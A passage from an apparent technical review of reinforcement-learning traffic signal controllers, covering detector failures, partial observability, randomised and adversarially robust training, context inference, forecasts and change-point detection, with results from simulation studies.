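The two studies' results probably differ because the controllers faced different problems. Rodrigues and Azevedo replaced one repeating pattern with another, so the controller had only one new policy to learn. With random incidents, the best policy changes with every blockage, and an agent that adjusts its weights to one blocked street may be worse prepared for the next.

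### Detectors that fail

Rodrigues and Azevedo also simulated failing detectors. A failed detector reported a queue of zero, just as it would for an empty lane, so the controller could leave a full lane waiting at a red light. Each detector switched at random between working and failing, and was not working about a sixth of the time. Controllers trained only with working detectors became very unreliable.

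The controller's design includes several protections against detector failure. For each phase, the controller receives the longest queue among the lanes that phase serves, so one dead detector matters little if a neighbouring lane has a similar queue. It also receives the time since each phase last had a green, which doesn't depend on detectors. The controller was trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each update. This keeps the network from depending too heavily on any one unit and makes it spread its decision over several inputs.

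The table shows average travel times in seconds for controllers that had trained with failures. With all detectors working, the learned controller averaged 202 seconds, compared with 300 for the actuated signal and 341 for fixed-time signals.

| Failure | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Short failures, individual lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Short failures, whole phases | 355 | 286 |
| Long failures, individual lanes | 259 | 233 |
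| Long failures, whole phases | 437 | 281 |
| One lane dead for two hours | 223 | 215 |
| One phase dead for two hours | 241 | 234 |

Dropout helped in every case, most of all when readings for whole phases failed. Without it, the controller was then slower than a fixed timetable, even though it had trained with such failures. With dropout, it stayed ahead of an actuated signal whose detectors all worked, but when whole phases failed its lead was only 14 to 20 seconds, with standard deviations of 14 to 31. Rodrigues and Azevedo did not test the actuated signal with failing detectors, which would have been a fairer comparison.

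Detector faults also weaken conventional controllers. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that max-pressure control based on queue counts performed much worse as detectors missed a larger share of vehicles. The number of lanes with faulty detectors had a much smaller effect. A version that combined queue counts with data from connected vehicles was less sensitive to both.

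*Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for moving controllers from a simulator to real conditions, compares a deep Q-network with both conventional methods at increasing rates of sensor failure. The results below are for one junction, again in seconds of average travel time.

| Sensor-failure rate | Deep Q-network | Fixed-time | Max-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 154 | 198 | 273 |
| 20% | 154 | 198 | 269 |
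| 50% | 155 | 198 | 401 |
| 70% | 370 | 198 | 504 |

The deep Q-network's performance hardly changed until half the sensor readings had failed, then collapsed, so travel times would give an operator almost no warning. That threshold does not apply to every junction. At a second junction in the benchmark, with only 5% of sensors failing, travel time was 51 seconds longer than in training, compared with 11 seconds at the first. Fixed-time signals use no detectors, so their travel time was the same at every failure rate, which makes them a natural reference for how much sensor loss a controller can tolerate.

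### Identical readings, different traffic

A controller can also fail when all its detectors work, because the detectors don't measure everything that matters, a problem called partial observability. Two different traffic situations can then produce the same readings, and the controller has to respond to both in the same way.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a change in traffic can mislead a trained controller. In covariate shift, the controller receives readings that were rare or absent in training, but the best response to each is unchanged. More varied training can solve this. In concept shift, the readings are familiar, but traffic develops differently from the same starting point, so the best response changes. More training data alone cannot solve this,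 because the same reading needs different responses at different times.

Suppose ten vehicles are queuing on the west–east road. Extending their green light is worth 2 if few vehicles are following and 12 if many are. Switching to the north–south road is worth 6 either way. In the training traffic, few vehicles follow 80% of the time, so extending is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 on average, and a controller that measures only queues learns to switch.

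Then demand shifts towards the west–east road, and many vehicles follow 80% of the time. Extending the green is now worth 10 on average.

| Controller | Earns before the shift | Earns after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Queue readings only, frozen | 6 | 6 |
| Queue readings only, after relearning | 6 | 10 |
| Queue and density readings, frozen | 7.2 | 10.8 |

A controller that also measures density can detect the vehicles behind the queue, so it makes the right choice each time. It gets more reward before the shift, adjusts to it immediately, and never needs to relearn. The queue-only controller gets less reward even after relearning, because it still responds the same way to two different situations.

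The same effect explains why only the queue-only agents in the experiment by Alegre et al. had to relearn a traffic pattern when it returned. All the agents stored their values in tables, and the queue-only agents used the same entries for both patterns. Agents that also measured density mostly used different entries for each pattern, so learning in one pattern left the values for the other largely unchanged.

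A deep network would not get all of this protection, because continued training could still cause catastrophic forgetting. Freezing the weights avoids that problem, as long as the network has already trained on both patterns.

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues attributed the deep Q-networks' fragility to their reliance on detailed local measurements, and MPLight's steadier results on the grid to its simpler pressure readings. This is compatible with the experiment by Alegre et al., in which extra readings helped, if the agents' experience differs. Extra readings help a controller distinguish patterns it has learned, but when conditions are entirely new, they also give a neural network more unfamiliar combinations to misjudge.

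Where detectors are placed matters as much as what they count. In the Ingolstadt network that Nguyen and colleagues used in 2026, roads often widen into several turning lanes just before the junction, and the controllers received readings only for those lanes. Half of these lanes were no longer than about 24 metres, enough for three or four cars. The controllers could not detect vehicles queuing further back, which made up roughly 60% of the queues on the approaches where the researchers could also measure that zone.

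A short lane with four cars and nothing behind it gave the same reading as one with four cars and forty more waiting. When Nguyen and colleagues added a count of the hidden vehicles, average travel time fell from 310 to 268 seconds under max-pressure control and from 306 to 233 seconds under GNN-MPC, which uses a learned model of traffic. Without the count, GNN-MPC was only slightly better than max-pressure control.

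Hidden queues also distort performance measurements. Under max-pressure control, 193 of the 4,240 vehicles scheduled per run never entered the simulated network because the roads at its edge were full. Averaging travel time over only the vehicles that entered would make the controller look better than it was, so Nguyen and colleagues counted travel time from each vehicle's planned departure.

GNN-MPC also received the location of each incident and the number of blocked lanes. Removing this information increased travel time by only 2 seconds on the grid and had no clear effect in Ingolstadt. The queues behind a blockage probably already provide most of the useful information, as long as the detectors can measure them. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that incident reports arrive instantly and without errors, so real reports would probably help even less. They had no incident-free runs on the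 Ingolstadt network, so they could not separate the effect of the incidents there from that of heavy traffic.

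## Can a controller be trained in advance for changes it will meet?

Engineers can try to prepare a controller for change in simulation, so that its weights can stay fixed after deployment. More varied training can prepare it for covariate shift, where the readings are unfamiliar. For concept shift, where familiar readings need a new response, the controller also needs more information, such as a record of recent traffic or a forecast of arriving traffic.

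### Randomising the training conditions

Domain randomisation means changing the simulator's settings, such as demand, driver behaviour or detector noise, between training runs. Huang and colleagues point out that if queues build up the same way in every run, a controller can earn a good reward by following a fixed rule, such as changing phase after 15 seconds, without learning to respond to the detectors.

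A simulation of five signals in Taoyuan randomised the turning ratios, the shares of vehicles that turn left, turn right or go straight on. At the start of each run, the program multiplies each share by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number between −δ and δ, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Suppose 60% of vehicles go straight, 25% turn left and 15% turn right, and the random numbers are 0.2, −0.4 and 0. The shares become 72%, 15% and 15%, which add up to 102%, so rescaling gives about 70.6%, 14.7% and 14.7%.

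They deliberately kept the total volume fixed. Waiting time rises with volume under any policy, so varying the volume would change the reward for reasons unrelated to policy quality, which can destabilise training.

The controllers trained only on peak traffic. The table gives average travel times in seconds.

| Readings each signal receives | Peak, fixed ratios | Peak, randomised ratios | Off-peak, fixed ratios | Off-peak, randomised ratios |
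|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own junction | 266 | 243 | 132 | 129 |
| Its own junction and direct neighbours | 250 | 231 | 130 | 124 |
| The whole network | 262 | 256 | 136 | 119 |

Training on randomised ratios gave shorter travel times than training on fixed ratios in all six comparisons. Off-peak, every controller trained on fixed ratios was slower than the fixed-time plan, which averaged 129 seconds. Off-peak traffic was much lighter than any in training, so the benefit extended to conditions not seen in training. However, when controllers used readings from direct neighbours, average waiting time at peak was 7% longer with randomised ratios than with fixed ones.

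Wider randomisation can harm training. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025), a study of mobile-phone networks, warns that unconstrained random settings can be physically implausible, such as hundreds of devices within a 100-metre cell, and can misguide learning. Randomisation can also make rewards vary so much that training does not converge or the neural network forgets what it learned.

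A common remedy is curriculum learning, which trains a controller on easy conditions and gradually makes them harder. *Automatic Curriculum Generation for Learning Adaptation in Networking* (2022) presents Genet, which builds such a sequence automatically for controllers of internet congestion and video streaming. A traffic signal controller could similarly train first on ordinary morning traffic, then on surges, then on lane closures.

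### Training for the worst mixture

Randomised training usually maximises average performance, so a rare and difficult traffic pattern has little influence on the policy. Distributionally robust training instead looks for the policy π that does best under the worst mixture of demand patterns:

max over π of min over w of [ w₁J₁(π) + w₂J₂(π) + … + w_K J_K(π) ]

Here J₁(π) is the expected return under pattern 1, and so on for all K patterns. The weights w are nonnegative and sum to 1. If any such weights are allowed, the worst mixture puts all the weight on the pattern with the lowest return, because a weighted average can't be lower than its smallest term. The objective is then to maximise the lowest return across the K patterns.

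The policy with the best average return can differ from the one with the best worst-case return. The table gives invented delays in seconds per vehicle, where a lower delay means a higher return.

| Policy | Morning peak | Midday | After a football match | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 70 | 55 | 70 |

Policy A has the better average, but policy B has the better worst case. The choice also depends on which mixtures the designer allows. If the match pattern can have at most 20% of the weight, the worst mixture puts the other 80% on the morning peak. Policy A then averages 44 seconds and policy B 54, so robust training would result in A. B is the better choice only if the match pattern can have more than 40% of the weight.

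With a neural network and a traffic simulator, nobody can calculate the worst mixture exactly, so researchers train a second network, an adversary, to find traffic demand that makes the controller perform badly. Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026) write in *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* that earlier robust methods for traffic signals dealt mainly with disturbed sensor readings, whereas their adversary changes the demand.

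### Nine junctions modelled on Athens

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* describes an earlier version of the method, tested on a simulated 3×3 grid. The spacing of the junctions came from central Athens, but the streets were simplified to four lanes in each direction. Training had three stages:

1. A PPO controller, with one policy shared by all nine signals, trained on uniform demand. Each of 12 entry points sent 400 vehicles an hour, spread evenly over the other 11.
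2. The researchers froze the controller and trained the adversary against it. They prepared eight demand patterns, one from recorded vehicle movements in Athens and seven synthetic. Every ten minutes the adversary chose a blend of the eight, and its reward was the total time that vehicles spent waiting.
3. They froze the adversary and continued training the controller on the demand that the adversary chose.

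The adversary's blends differ slightly from the mixtures in the formula, because the adversary averages the traffic itself and the formula averages the returns under separate patterns. Half of a north–south surge plus half of a west–east surge is fairly balanced demand, which may be easier to handle than either surge. The adversary can still come close to any single pattern by giving that pattern nearly all the weight.

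The researchers then tested frozen policies on each pattern in ten one-hour runs. The table shows the average number of queued vehicles in the network for three of the nine test patterns.

| Demand pattern | Trained on uniform demand only | After robust training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens recordings | 105.2 | 32.9 | 69% |
| Hardest pattern for the robust controller | 64.6 | 51.3 | 21% |
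| Sioux Falls, absent from all training | 65.7 | 38.4 | 42% |

The headline 51% reduction compares each controller's worst result, 105.2 for the first controller and 51.3 for the robust one. The two results come from different patterns, because robust training improved results on the Athens pattern so much that another pattern became the hardest. The worst average speed rose from 4.7 to 6.5 metres per second.

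The comparison is biased towards the robust controller, which had trained on the test patterns, apart from Sioux Falls, and had about 28% more simulated time. The other controller had trained only on uniform demand. The study includes no controller that trained on all eight patterns with equal weight, so its results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the worst-case objective and how much from varied training. It also includes no fixed-time, actuated or max-pressure signals.

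One result suggests that the extra training itself mattered. Queues fell by at least 21% on every pattern, including a nearly uniform one that closely resembled the first controller's training demand. Protection against unusual traffic can't easily explain the improvement on that pattern.

### A second test, with better-prepared baselines

The 2026 study by Pei and colleagues used a 25-junction grid and a 30-signal network in Monaco, with 11 demand patterns. It improved the comparison by giving every baseline all 11 patterns, one after another, for ten minutes each. The adversary also kept learning while the controller retrained, so it could find new weaknesses as old ones disappeared. The study applied the method to four learning algorithms, including Chu and colleagues' MA2C, in which neighbouring signals share their recent choices.

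The table shows the average number of queued vehicles under whichever demand pattern was worst for each controller.

| Algorithm | Grid, baseline | Grid, robust | Monaco, baseline | Monaco, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 250 | 34 | 215 | 55 |
| Independent actor-critic | 220 | 180 | 203 | 55 |
| MA2C | 203 | 149 | 49 | 47 |
| Independent Q-learning, linear model | 351 | 280 | 315 | 81 |

Robust training shortened the worst queue in all eight comparisons, by 3% to 87%. The gain was smallest for MA2C in Monaco, where its baseline already had a shorter worst queue than the other three algorithms had after robust training. All four algorithms also improved on a twelfth pattern that they had not trained on.

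Average queues also fell, with PPO's average on the grid dropping from 94.5 vehicles to 16.7. A controller that already had the best average policy for the 11 patterns could not have improved its average by training on harder mixtures of them, so the PPO baseline must have been far from converged.

The robust versions may have outperformed the baselines partly because they trained for longer. The baselines trained for a million steps, or about 760 simulated episodes if each step is one five-second decision. The robust versions started from those baselines and trained for another 1,000 episodes. Pei and colleagues argue that concentrating on hard patterns makes training more efficient, which is plausible, but they leave longer baseline training and comparisons with established adaptive signals to future work. Until someone runs those tests, the gains from the worst-case objective itself remain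 uncertain.

### Inferring the context from recent traffic

A more robust policy still has to respond the same way to the same readings. If it also receives a record of recent traffic, it can infer the current context and adjust its response without changing its weights.

Two minutes of vehicle counts could be enough to tell apart the two contexts simulated by Alegre et al. On one west–east route, a vehicle arrived every three seconds in the balanced context and every two seconds in the other, so in two minutes a detector would count about 40 vehicles in the first and about 60 in the second. If arrivals are random and the two contexts are equally likely beforehand, a count of 58 makes the second context about 34 times as likely as the first. Learning a policy from scratch in the same simulation took nearly three hours.

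Researchers have several ways to build such a memory into a controller:

- A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one decision to the next and updates them with each new reading.
- A context encoder compresses recent history into a few numbers, often called a latent variable, and passes them to the policy. *MetaVIM* (2021) does this for traffic signals.
- In in-context reinforcement learning, a network, often a transformer, receives a record of recent observations, actions and rewards as part of its input. Run and Ding define the approach by its fixed weights, since all adaptation happens through this record.

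These designs overlap with meta-learning, in which a program trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Some meta-learning methods, such as *MetaLight*, adapt by changing the weights. *MetaLight* uses earlier experience to speed up learning at a new junction, so it belongs with methods that keep learning after deployment. *Bayesian Meta-reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Zou and Qin, 2020) found that earlier meta-learning controllers adapted unreliably and trained unstably in complex situations, and proposed a Bayesian version to address this.

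When traffic changes, old evidence can mislead a controller that has memory. Suppose it uses the last ten minutes of counts and assumes that one context applied throughout. Two minutes after a switch from the balanced context to the other, it has counted about 220 vehicles. Over ten minutes, the balanced context would produce 200 and the new one 300, so the controller would calculate that the old context was about 50,000 times as likely. Its estimate would not change until nearly five minutes after the switch.

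A two-minute record would correct the estimate in about one minute, but random variation would make balanced traffic look like the other context about 7% of the time. The trade-off resembles the choice of restart interval in regret theory. A recurrent network or transformer can learn when to discard old evidence, but only if the context changes during some training runs. Otherwise, old evidence is always valid and training does not reward discarding it.

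Run and Ding argue that good results on new tasks don't show that an agent can adapt to change. They recommend measuring recovery after a shift and sensitivity to outdated history, so tests need to include changes mid-run. *Deep Reinforcement Meta-Learning and Self-Organization in Complex Systems* (Korecki, 2023) compares deep reinforcement learning with self-organising signals in a simulated city. It finds general limitations in the deep controllers, even with state-of-the-art meta-learning. Controllers with memory therefore need to be compared with conventional baselines as much as those without.

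### A controller that switches its goal

In *A meta–reinforcement learning algorithm for traffic signal control* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2023), Keemin Sohn's team at Chung-Ang University in Seoul used a latent variable to handle a change in the reward. The reward changes because the goal of signal control depends on congestion. Signals should minimise delay in light traffic and maximise throughput, the number of vehicles that get through, when traffic is saturated.

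The two goals can call for different timings. If each phase change takes two seconds of yellow, changing after every ten seconds of green loses 17% of the time, compared with 4% when changing after every 50 seconds. Long greens therefore move more vehicles through a saturated junction, but in light traffic they keep drivers waiting at red while few vehicles cross. An agent with one fixed reward would be optimizing for the wrong goal in one of the two conditions, and if engineers switched the reward without signalling the change to the agent, the problem would no longer be a fixed MDP.

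The controller infers from traffic whether the network is saturated, encodes this in the latent variable, and applies the matching reward. According to Chung-Ang University (2022), the reward is +1 if performance improved compared with the previous interval and −1 if it worsened. This keeps rewards on the same scale in quiet and busy traffic, so jams can't dominate the training loss, but a tiny improvement gets the same reward as a large one.

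The team trained and tested the controller in a simulation of 15 junctions in southwest Seoul. After training, it adapted to new tasks without changing its weights, and it switched between goals without being told the traffic condition. This is good evidence that the latent variable can identify saturation, but identifying it does not guarantee shorter delays. The researchers called for a more precise method that allows for different saturation levels at different junctions. A network can have a jammed centre and quiet outskirts, and a single goal would then suit only part of it.

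### Adding forecasts to the input

Memory helps a controller infer what is coming from what has already happened. Forecasts and route data can supply that information directly. Let f be the number of vehicles about to arrive on each road. The transition probabilities that a controller faces are then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(f | s, context) × P(s′ | s, a, f)

where the sum runs over the possible values of f. When demand changes, the first term changes, but the second describes how queues grow and clear for a given set of arrivals, so it stays much the same. A controller that receives f as an input needs only the second term to predict the next state. Changes in demand then mostly alter how often it meets each input, which varied training can prepare it for.

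*FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to planned routes from navigation data. In its example, two vehicles wait on the north–south road and one on the west–east road, so a controller that uses only current queues gives north–south the green. But if four more vehicles will arrive from the west–east road within about 30 seconds, giving west–east the green is better. Navigation data could also reveal a crowd driving to a concert in a normally quiet area, which historical data could not predict.

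FutureLight forecasts traffic with a fast simulator that moves each vehicle along its planned route, lane by lane. A learned model estimates the travel time on each lane, and the simulator adds the wait at signals. The forecast becomes part of the state, and predicted congestion becomes part of the reward. The training target combines simulated rewards for the near future with the network's own estimate of later value, so it depends less on bootstrapping.

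Each new signal decision makes part of the forecast out of date, because it changes when vehicles will reach the next junction. Recalculating the whole forecast after each decision took 48 minutes in a New York test. FutureLight cut this to 0.6 minutes by recalculating only for the affected vehicles and stopping once it has the near-future information it needs. Xu and colleagues report that it consistently improved traffic performance and made training more than 30 times faster. They describe FutureLight as the first reinforcement-learning framework for traffic signals to use future route data, but *Book Your Green Wave* had already used navigation routes to control 16 simulated junctions in Hangzhou. Its method beat five others on queue length, speed and waiting time.

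Tests in *Sim2Signal* support the use of prediction in a related problem. When a signal change takes effect only after a countdown, the queues will have changed by the time the new phase starts. Two methods that predict the future traffic state, including PRLight from *Mitigating action hysteresis in traffic signal control*, removed most of the resulting loss in performance. A third method, which was trained under the same delay but acted on current readings, recovered far less.

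Forecasts don't make the problem fully stationary. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a decision every five seconds, the next 30 seconds account for only about 6% of the weight in the return, and the rest depends on later demand. Route data are also incomplete. In the FutureLight example, if one driver in four shared a route, the controller would on average detect one of the four approaching vehicles. The two roads would then appear equally busy, with two vehicles each. A crash would not show up in planned routes until drivers started to divert.

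### What advance training costs

Training on several demand patterns made the controller that Kwesiga and colleagues tested more robust, but each added pattern takes more computing time. Pei and colleagues point out that training on every possible traffic state would take an impractical amount. Robust training also requires training an adversary, which took 500 episodes in the Monaco and 25-junction tests before the controller's own retraining began. Extra hours of simulation are less of a burden than delays on a real road, but the training must be repeated whenever engineers change the network or the set of patterns.

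Robust training can also make a controller too cautious in ordinary traffic. In the invented example, suppose the match pattern accounts for 5% of traffic and the other two patterns share the rest equally. Policy A then averages 29 seconds of delay and policy B 49, so choosing B would add 20 seconds to the average delay to save 30 seconds after matches. The two robust-training studies found no such penalty, but their baselines were so easy to improve on that a penalty would have been hard to detect.

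The most serious limit is that training offers no guarantee outside the conditions it covers. Both robust-training studies varied where traffic came from and went to, but they kept the total volume nearly constant within each network, so they provide little evidence about surges in total demand. Neither study simulated accidents or road closures.

*SelectLight* (2026) tested controllers on a simulated network in Lianyungang, China, by doubling demand without retraining them. It compared each controller with the same method trained on the doubled demand. Independent PPO did 67% worse, a PPO method that uses a graph network did 26% worse, and SelectLight, which learns to choose among signal plans produced by a traffic-model optimiser, did 10% worse. Leaving part of the decision to the optimiser, which doesn't depend on training data, seems to have limited the performance loss.

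*CROSS* (2026) found a similar pattern on real traffic datasets that its controllers had not trained on. A rule-based pressure controller still performed strongly because it had no learned behavior that could become outdated, while learned controllers could get worse. The CROSS controller, which activates different parts of its network for different traffic patterns, reduced the gap but did not remove the trade-off.

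Preparing a controller for change can even make it perform worse. *Sim2Signal* compared 18 methods for protecting controllers against differences between training and deployment, including domain randomisation. On average, methods that estimated what had changed, such as the true vehicle count behind a noisy detector, worked better than methods that tried to make the policy insensitive to change. But randomisation did as well as estimation when driver behaviour changed, and it did best when the real signal allowed fewer phase changes, provided that a filter blocked forbidden ones. When detectors failed, even the best method for each case often left travel times longer than they were with no protection. Results also varied between road networks, so a method that works at one site needs testing again at the next.

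For rare events, engineers can add a second system to the frozen controller. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, which receives camera images, traffic measurements and the phase that the controller proposes. The model either keeps that phase or changes it to suit the event. In simulations with emergency vehicles and temporary traffic restrictions, which the controller had never trained on, this cut emergency vehicles' waiting time by up to 88.7% while ordinary traffic did about as well as before. Because the system relies on cameras at the junction, it would probably not help with a blockage two streets away until the queue came into view.

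## Can a controller detect a change and relearn while it is running?

Advance training prepares a controller only for the conditions its engineers simulated. When traffic changes in some other way, the controller has to detect the change from its own readings, which can take minutes. It then has to switch to a stored policy that fits or learn a new one while vehicles keep arriving, and that learning can take weeks.

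### Detecting a rise in arrivals

Change-point detection uses statistical tests to detect when the process generating the data has changed. The best known is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which dates from the 1950s.

Suppose vehicles reach a junction at random, 10 a minute on average, and an event nearby would raise the rate to 15. Each minute, the test compares how likely the latest count, x, is at each rate. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is

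x·ln(1.5) − 5

The test adds this number to a running score and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative. Because ln(1.5) is about 0.405, a count of 13 or more raises the score and a count of 12 or fewer lowers it. At 10 vehicles a minute the score tends to fall by 0.95 a minute, so it stays near zero. At 15 it tends to rise by 1.08 a minute.

The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5, counts of 14, 16, 13, 17 and 16 raise the score from zero to 0.7, 2.2, 2.4, 4.3 and 5.8, so the alarm comes in the fifth minute.

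| Threshold | Average delay before detection | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 4.6 minutes | At least 148 minutes |
| 8 | About 7.4 minutes | At least 2,981 minutes (two days) |

The delay is roughly the threshold divided by 1.08, while the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold (*Sequential change-point detection*, 2022). Raising the threshold by 1 therefore adds less than a minute of delay and multiplies the guaranteed time to a false alarm by 2.7. Flynn and Yoo note in *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) that no other test offers a better trade-off between false alarms and the worst-case delay. Their strict upper limit on that delay is about three minutes longer than the estimates in the table.

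A junction would need several tests, which makes false alarms more common. If eight movements each had a test with a threshold of 5, the guarantee would allow a false alarm about every 19 minutes.

### Where the test struggles

Small changes take much longer to detect. With a threshold of 8, a test designed for a rise from 10 to 12 vehicles a minute needs about 43 minutes, and one designed for a rise from 10 to 11 needs about 165 minutes, longer than a two-hour peak. If a test is designed for a rise to 15 vehicles a minute but the rate reaches only 12, the score still tends to fall slightly, so only a run of unusually high counts will trigger an alarm.

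The false-alarm guarantee assumes that each minute's count is independent of the last. Vehicles released by an upstream signal arrive in groups, so a real junction would probably have more false alarms than the guarantee suggests. Counting vehicles over whole signal cycles would help.

Flynn and Yoo's own method, Kernel CUSUM, doesn't require the new distribution to be known. It compares each pair of new readings with a pair drawn from a store of ordinary data, and adds the difference, minus a fixed allowance, to the score. In an illustration where the spread of the data doubled at step 200, ordinary CUSUM detected the change at step 212 and the kernel version at step 225. This is only one run of each, with different thresholds, but some extra delay is expected because the kernel version uses less information about the change.

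### One policy for each context

Once a test detects a change, the simplest response is to restart learning, as many of the algorithms with regret guarantees do. Restarting discards knowledge that will be useful when the old traffic pattern returns, so several researchers have built controllers that keep a separate model or policy for each context.

An early example is RLCD, which da Silva and colleagues proposed in 2006. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019), RLCD learns a model of each context's transition probabilities and rewards, and scores how badly each model predicts recent experience. It treats the context with the lowest error as the current one, and creates a new model if every error is high. The method doesn't need to know the number of contexts, but it uses a lot of memory and depends on a threshold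 that is hard to set. In Padakandla and colleagues' tests, it created more than four models after a single change.

Padakandla and colleagues' alternative, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate Q-table for each context and does not model the transitions. The agent runs a change-point test on the sequence of states and rewards, and when the test detects a change, it switches to the next context's table. The method requires the order of the contexts but not their start times. Such an order is realistic for daily peaks but not for crashes.

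Context Q-learning was tested on a simulated junction with four incoming lanes. The agent observed whether the queue in each lane was low, medium or high and chose a green light lasting 20 to 70 seconds. The simulation ran for a million seconds, or about 12 days, and traffic volumes changed once, halfway through. Context Q-learning had a long-run cost, based on queue lengths, of about 1,100, compared with 1,400 for ordinary Q-learning. In a more abstract test where two contexts alternated, it earned only 9% more reward than ordinary Q-learning, which was less than the variation between runs.

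Padakandla and colleagues also point out that detecting a change requires exploration as much as learning does. If a change makes another action better but doesn't affect the results of the current policy, the agent can detect it only by occasionally trying other actions, even when it already has a good policy for every context.

Detection thresholds may not transfer between problems. Padakandla and colleagues tested an existing method that starts taking more informative actions when the evidence of a change passes one threshold and switches policy when it passes a second. With thresholds suited to a problem with five states and five actions, the method detected 80% of changes. With the same thresholds, it detected none on problems with eight states and eight actions or twelve of each.

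Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to know the order of contexts. Their method, MBCD, trains neural networks to predict the next state and reward in each context. A version of CUSUM for several variables then uses those predictions to decide whether the context has changed. If a known context fits, MBCD reuses that context's policy; otherwise, it creates a new model and policy. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and meta-learning methods on simulated control tasks. The theory assumes that the probabilities before and after the change are known, but MBCD estimates them, so its guarantees depend on how accurate its predictions are.

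### Separate policies or one policy

The most thorough test of these ideas comes from computer systems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) simulated a program that distributes web requests among ten servers. One request in ten took ten times as long as normal. To avoid waiting for slow requests, the program could send a duplicate request to a second server after a timeout and use whichever answer came first. A shorter timeout avoids more of these waits but adds load, which can lengthen queues.

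Every half second, the agent chose one of six timeouts for sending duplicate requests, between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or chose to send no duplicates. Its reward was minus the 95th-percentile latency, the delay that the slowest 5% of requests exceeded. The demand came from recordings of a large web service in February 2018. As at a traffic junction, queues build up when arrivals exceed capacity, and the best action depends on the arrival rate.

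The agents used an actor-critic method and took about 728,000 decisions to learn one workload. An agent that explored only at the start failed when the workload changed, while one that explored once for each new workload learned a good policy for each.

Hamadanian and colleagues then compared a single policy with a set of policies, one per workload. A simple classifier chose among the policies using the arrival rate and job size.

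| How long each workload lasted | Single policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| As long as learning takes (about four days) | Much worse, even when it received the workload readings | Better |
| A thousandth of that time (about six minutes) | As good as separate policies if it received the workload readings | Good if each policy also received the workload readings |

When workloads changed slowly, the single policy trained on one workload for so long that it forgot the others. Giving it the arrival rate and job size didn't help, because those readings hardly varied during each stretch of training. When workloads changed quickly, each stretch included all of them, so the single policy learned how to respond to each. Separate policies then performed worse unless each could also detect that it was facing the wrong workload, because the classifier often relied on outdated readings. Separate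 policies with workload readings were the most reliable, and the classifier could be wrong 10% of the time without reducing performance.

A signal that decides every five seconds would take 42 days to make 728,000 decisions, and about an hour to make a thousandth of that number. If a signal controller learned at the same rate, the daily cycle of peaks would count as fast change, and one policy with good demand readings could be enough. Roadworks lasting three months would count as slow change and favour a separate policy. For a controller that learned in a few thousand decisions, like the Q-tables that Alegre et al. trained on their sixteen-junction grid, even a morning peak would count as slow change.

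### Four ways to fill a replay memory

A single deep Q-network could, in principle, avoid forgetting by replaying old experience. Hamadanian and colleagues tested four ways of choosing what to keep, and each had a weakness:

- A large memory kept almost everything. When a new workload appeared late in training, its share of the samples was too small for the network to learn it well.
- A small memory kept only recent experience. The network forgot earlier workloads, even when three of them took turns regularly.
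- A pair of memories, one large and one small, supplied equal numbers of samples. This worked best when a new workload appeared, but did badly when a workload returned after a long absence. The small memory no longer held it, and the large one held mostly common workloads.
- A separate memory for each workload, sampled equally, handled the long absence well but learned a new workload less well than the pair of memories did. It also needed a classifier to sort the experience.

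No strategy worked well on every schedule, but the separate actor-critic policies were more robust. Replay doesn't remove the need to detect changes, because the agent still has to determine when to explore again.

Traffic on a road changes on all of these schedules at once. Weekday peaks alternate regularly, a new shopping centre adds an unrecorded pattern, and heavy snow may return after two years. An engineer using replay would therefore need to protect rare patterns, probably by storing them separately.

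### Generic detection on real workloads

In the comparisons above, the researchers switched between recordings at set times. They also tested complete systems on two recordings in which the workload changed naturally. Their system grouped workloads by arrival rate and job size, trained a policy for each group, and explored once per group. They compared it to a single actor-critic policy with workload readings, a deep Q-network with the pair of memories, and MBCD, the general-purpose detector by Alegre and colleagues.

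In the first recording, demand rose and fell gradually over a day. The system with separate policies did 22% better on average than the single policy, and up to twice as well. The single policy had finished exploring when demand was moderate and could only fine-tune its behaviour afterwards, so it did relatively poorly when demand was high or low. MBCD and the deep Q-network did no better than the single policy.

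MBCD originally created hundreds of models. Hamadanian and colleagues raised its alarm threshold to 300,000, at least a thousand times the default, so that it would create as many models as their own system. MBCD still failed to identify the workloads, because it declares a change when its predictions stop matching events. In a system with large random variation, predictions often fail without any change, and gradual change never produces a clear break.

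The second recording switched often and abruptly between idle and busy periods. MBCD needs each workload to last a minimum time after a change, but these workloads did not, so it created models more or less at random. The separate policies again did best. The single policy handled busy periods well but idle ones poorly, because the much larger delays in busy periods dominated its training.

Poor detection may not explain the whole gap between MBCD and the best system, because the two also used different learning algorithms. But MBCD's failure to identify the workloads was a separate finding, and it is relevant to junctions, where random arrivals and gradual peaks are normal.

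The lesson for traffic is to monitor a few quantities known to matter, such as arrivals on each approach and the shares of vehicles that turn. Engineers would have to choose quantities that together would reveal every important change. Arrivals alone would not reveal a lane closure just beyond the junction, but the number of vehicles that leave per second of green would.

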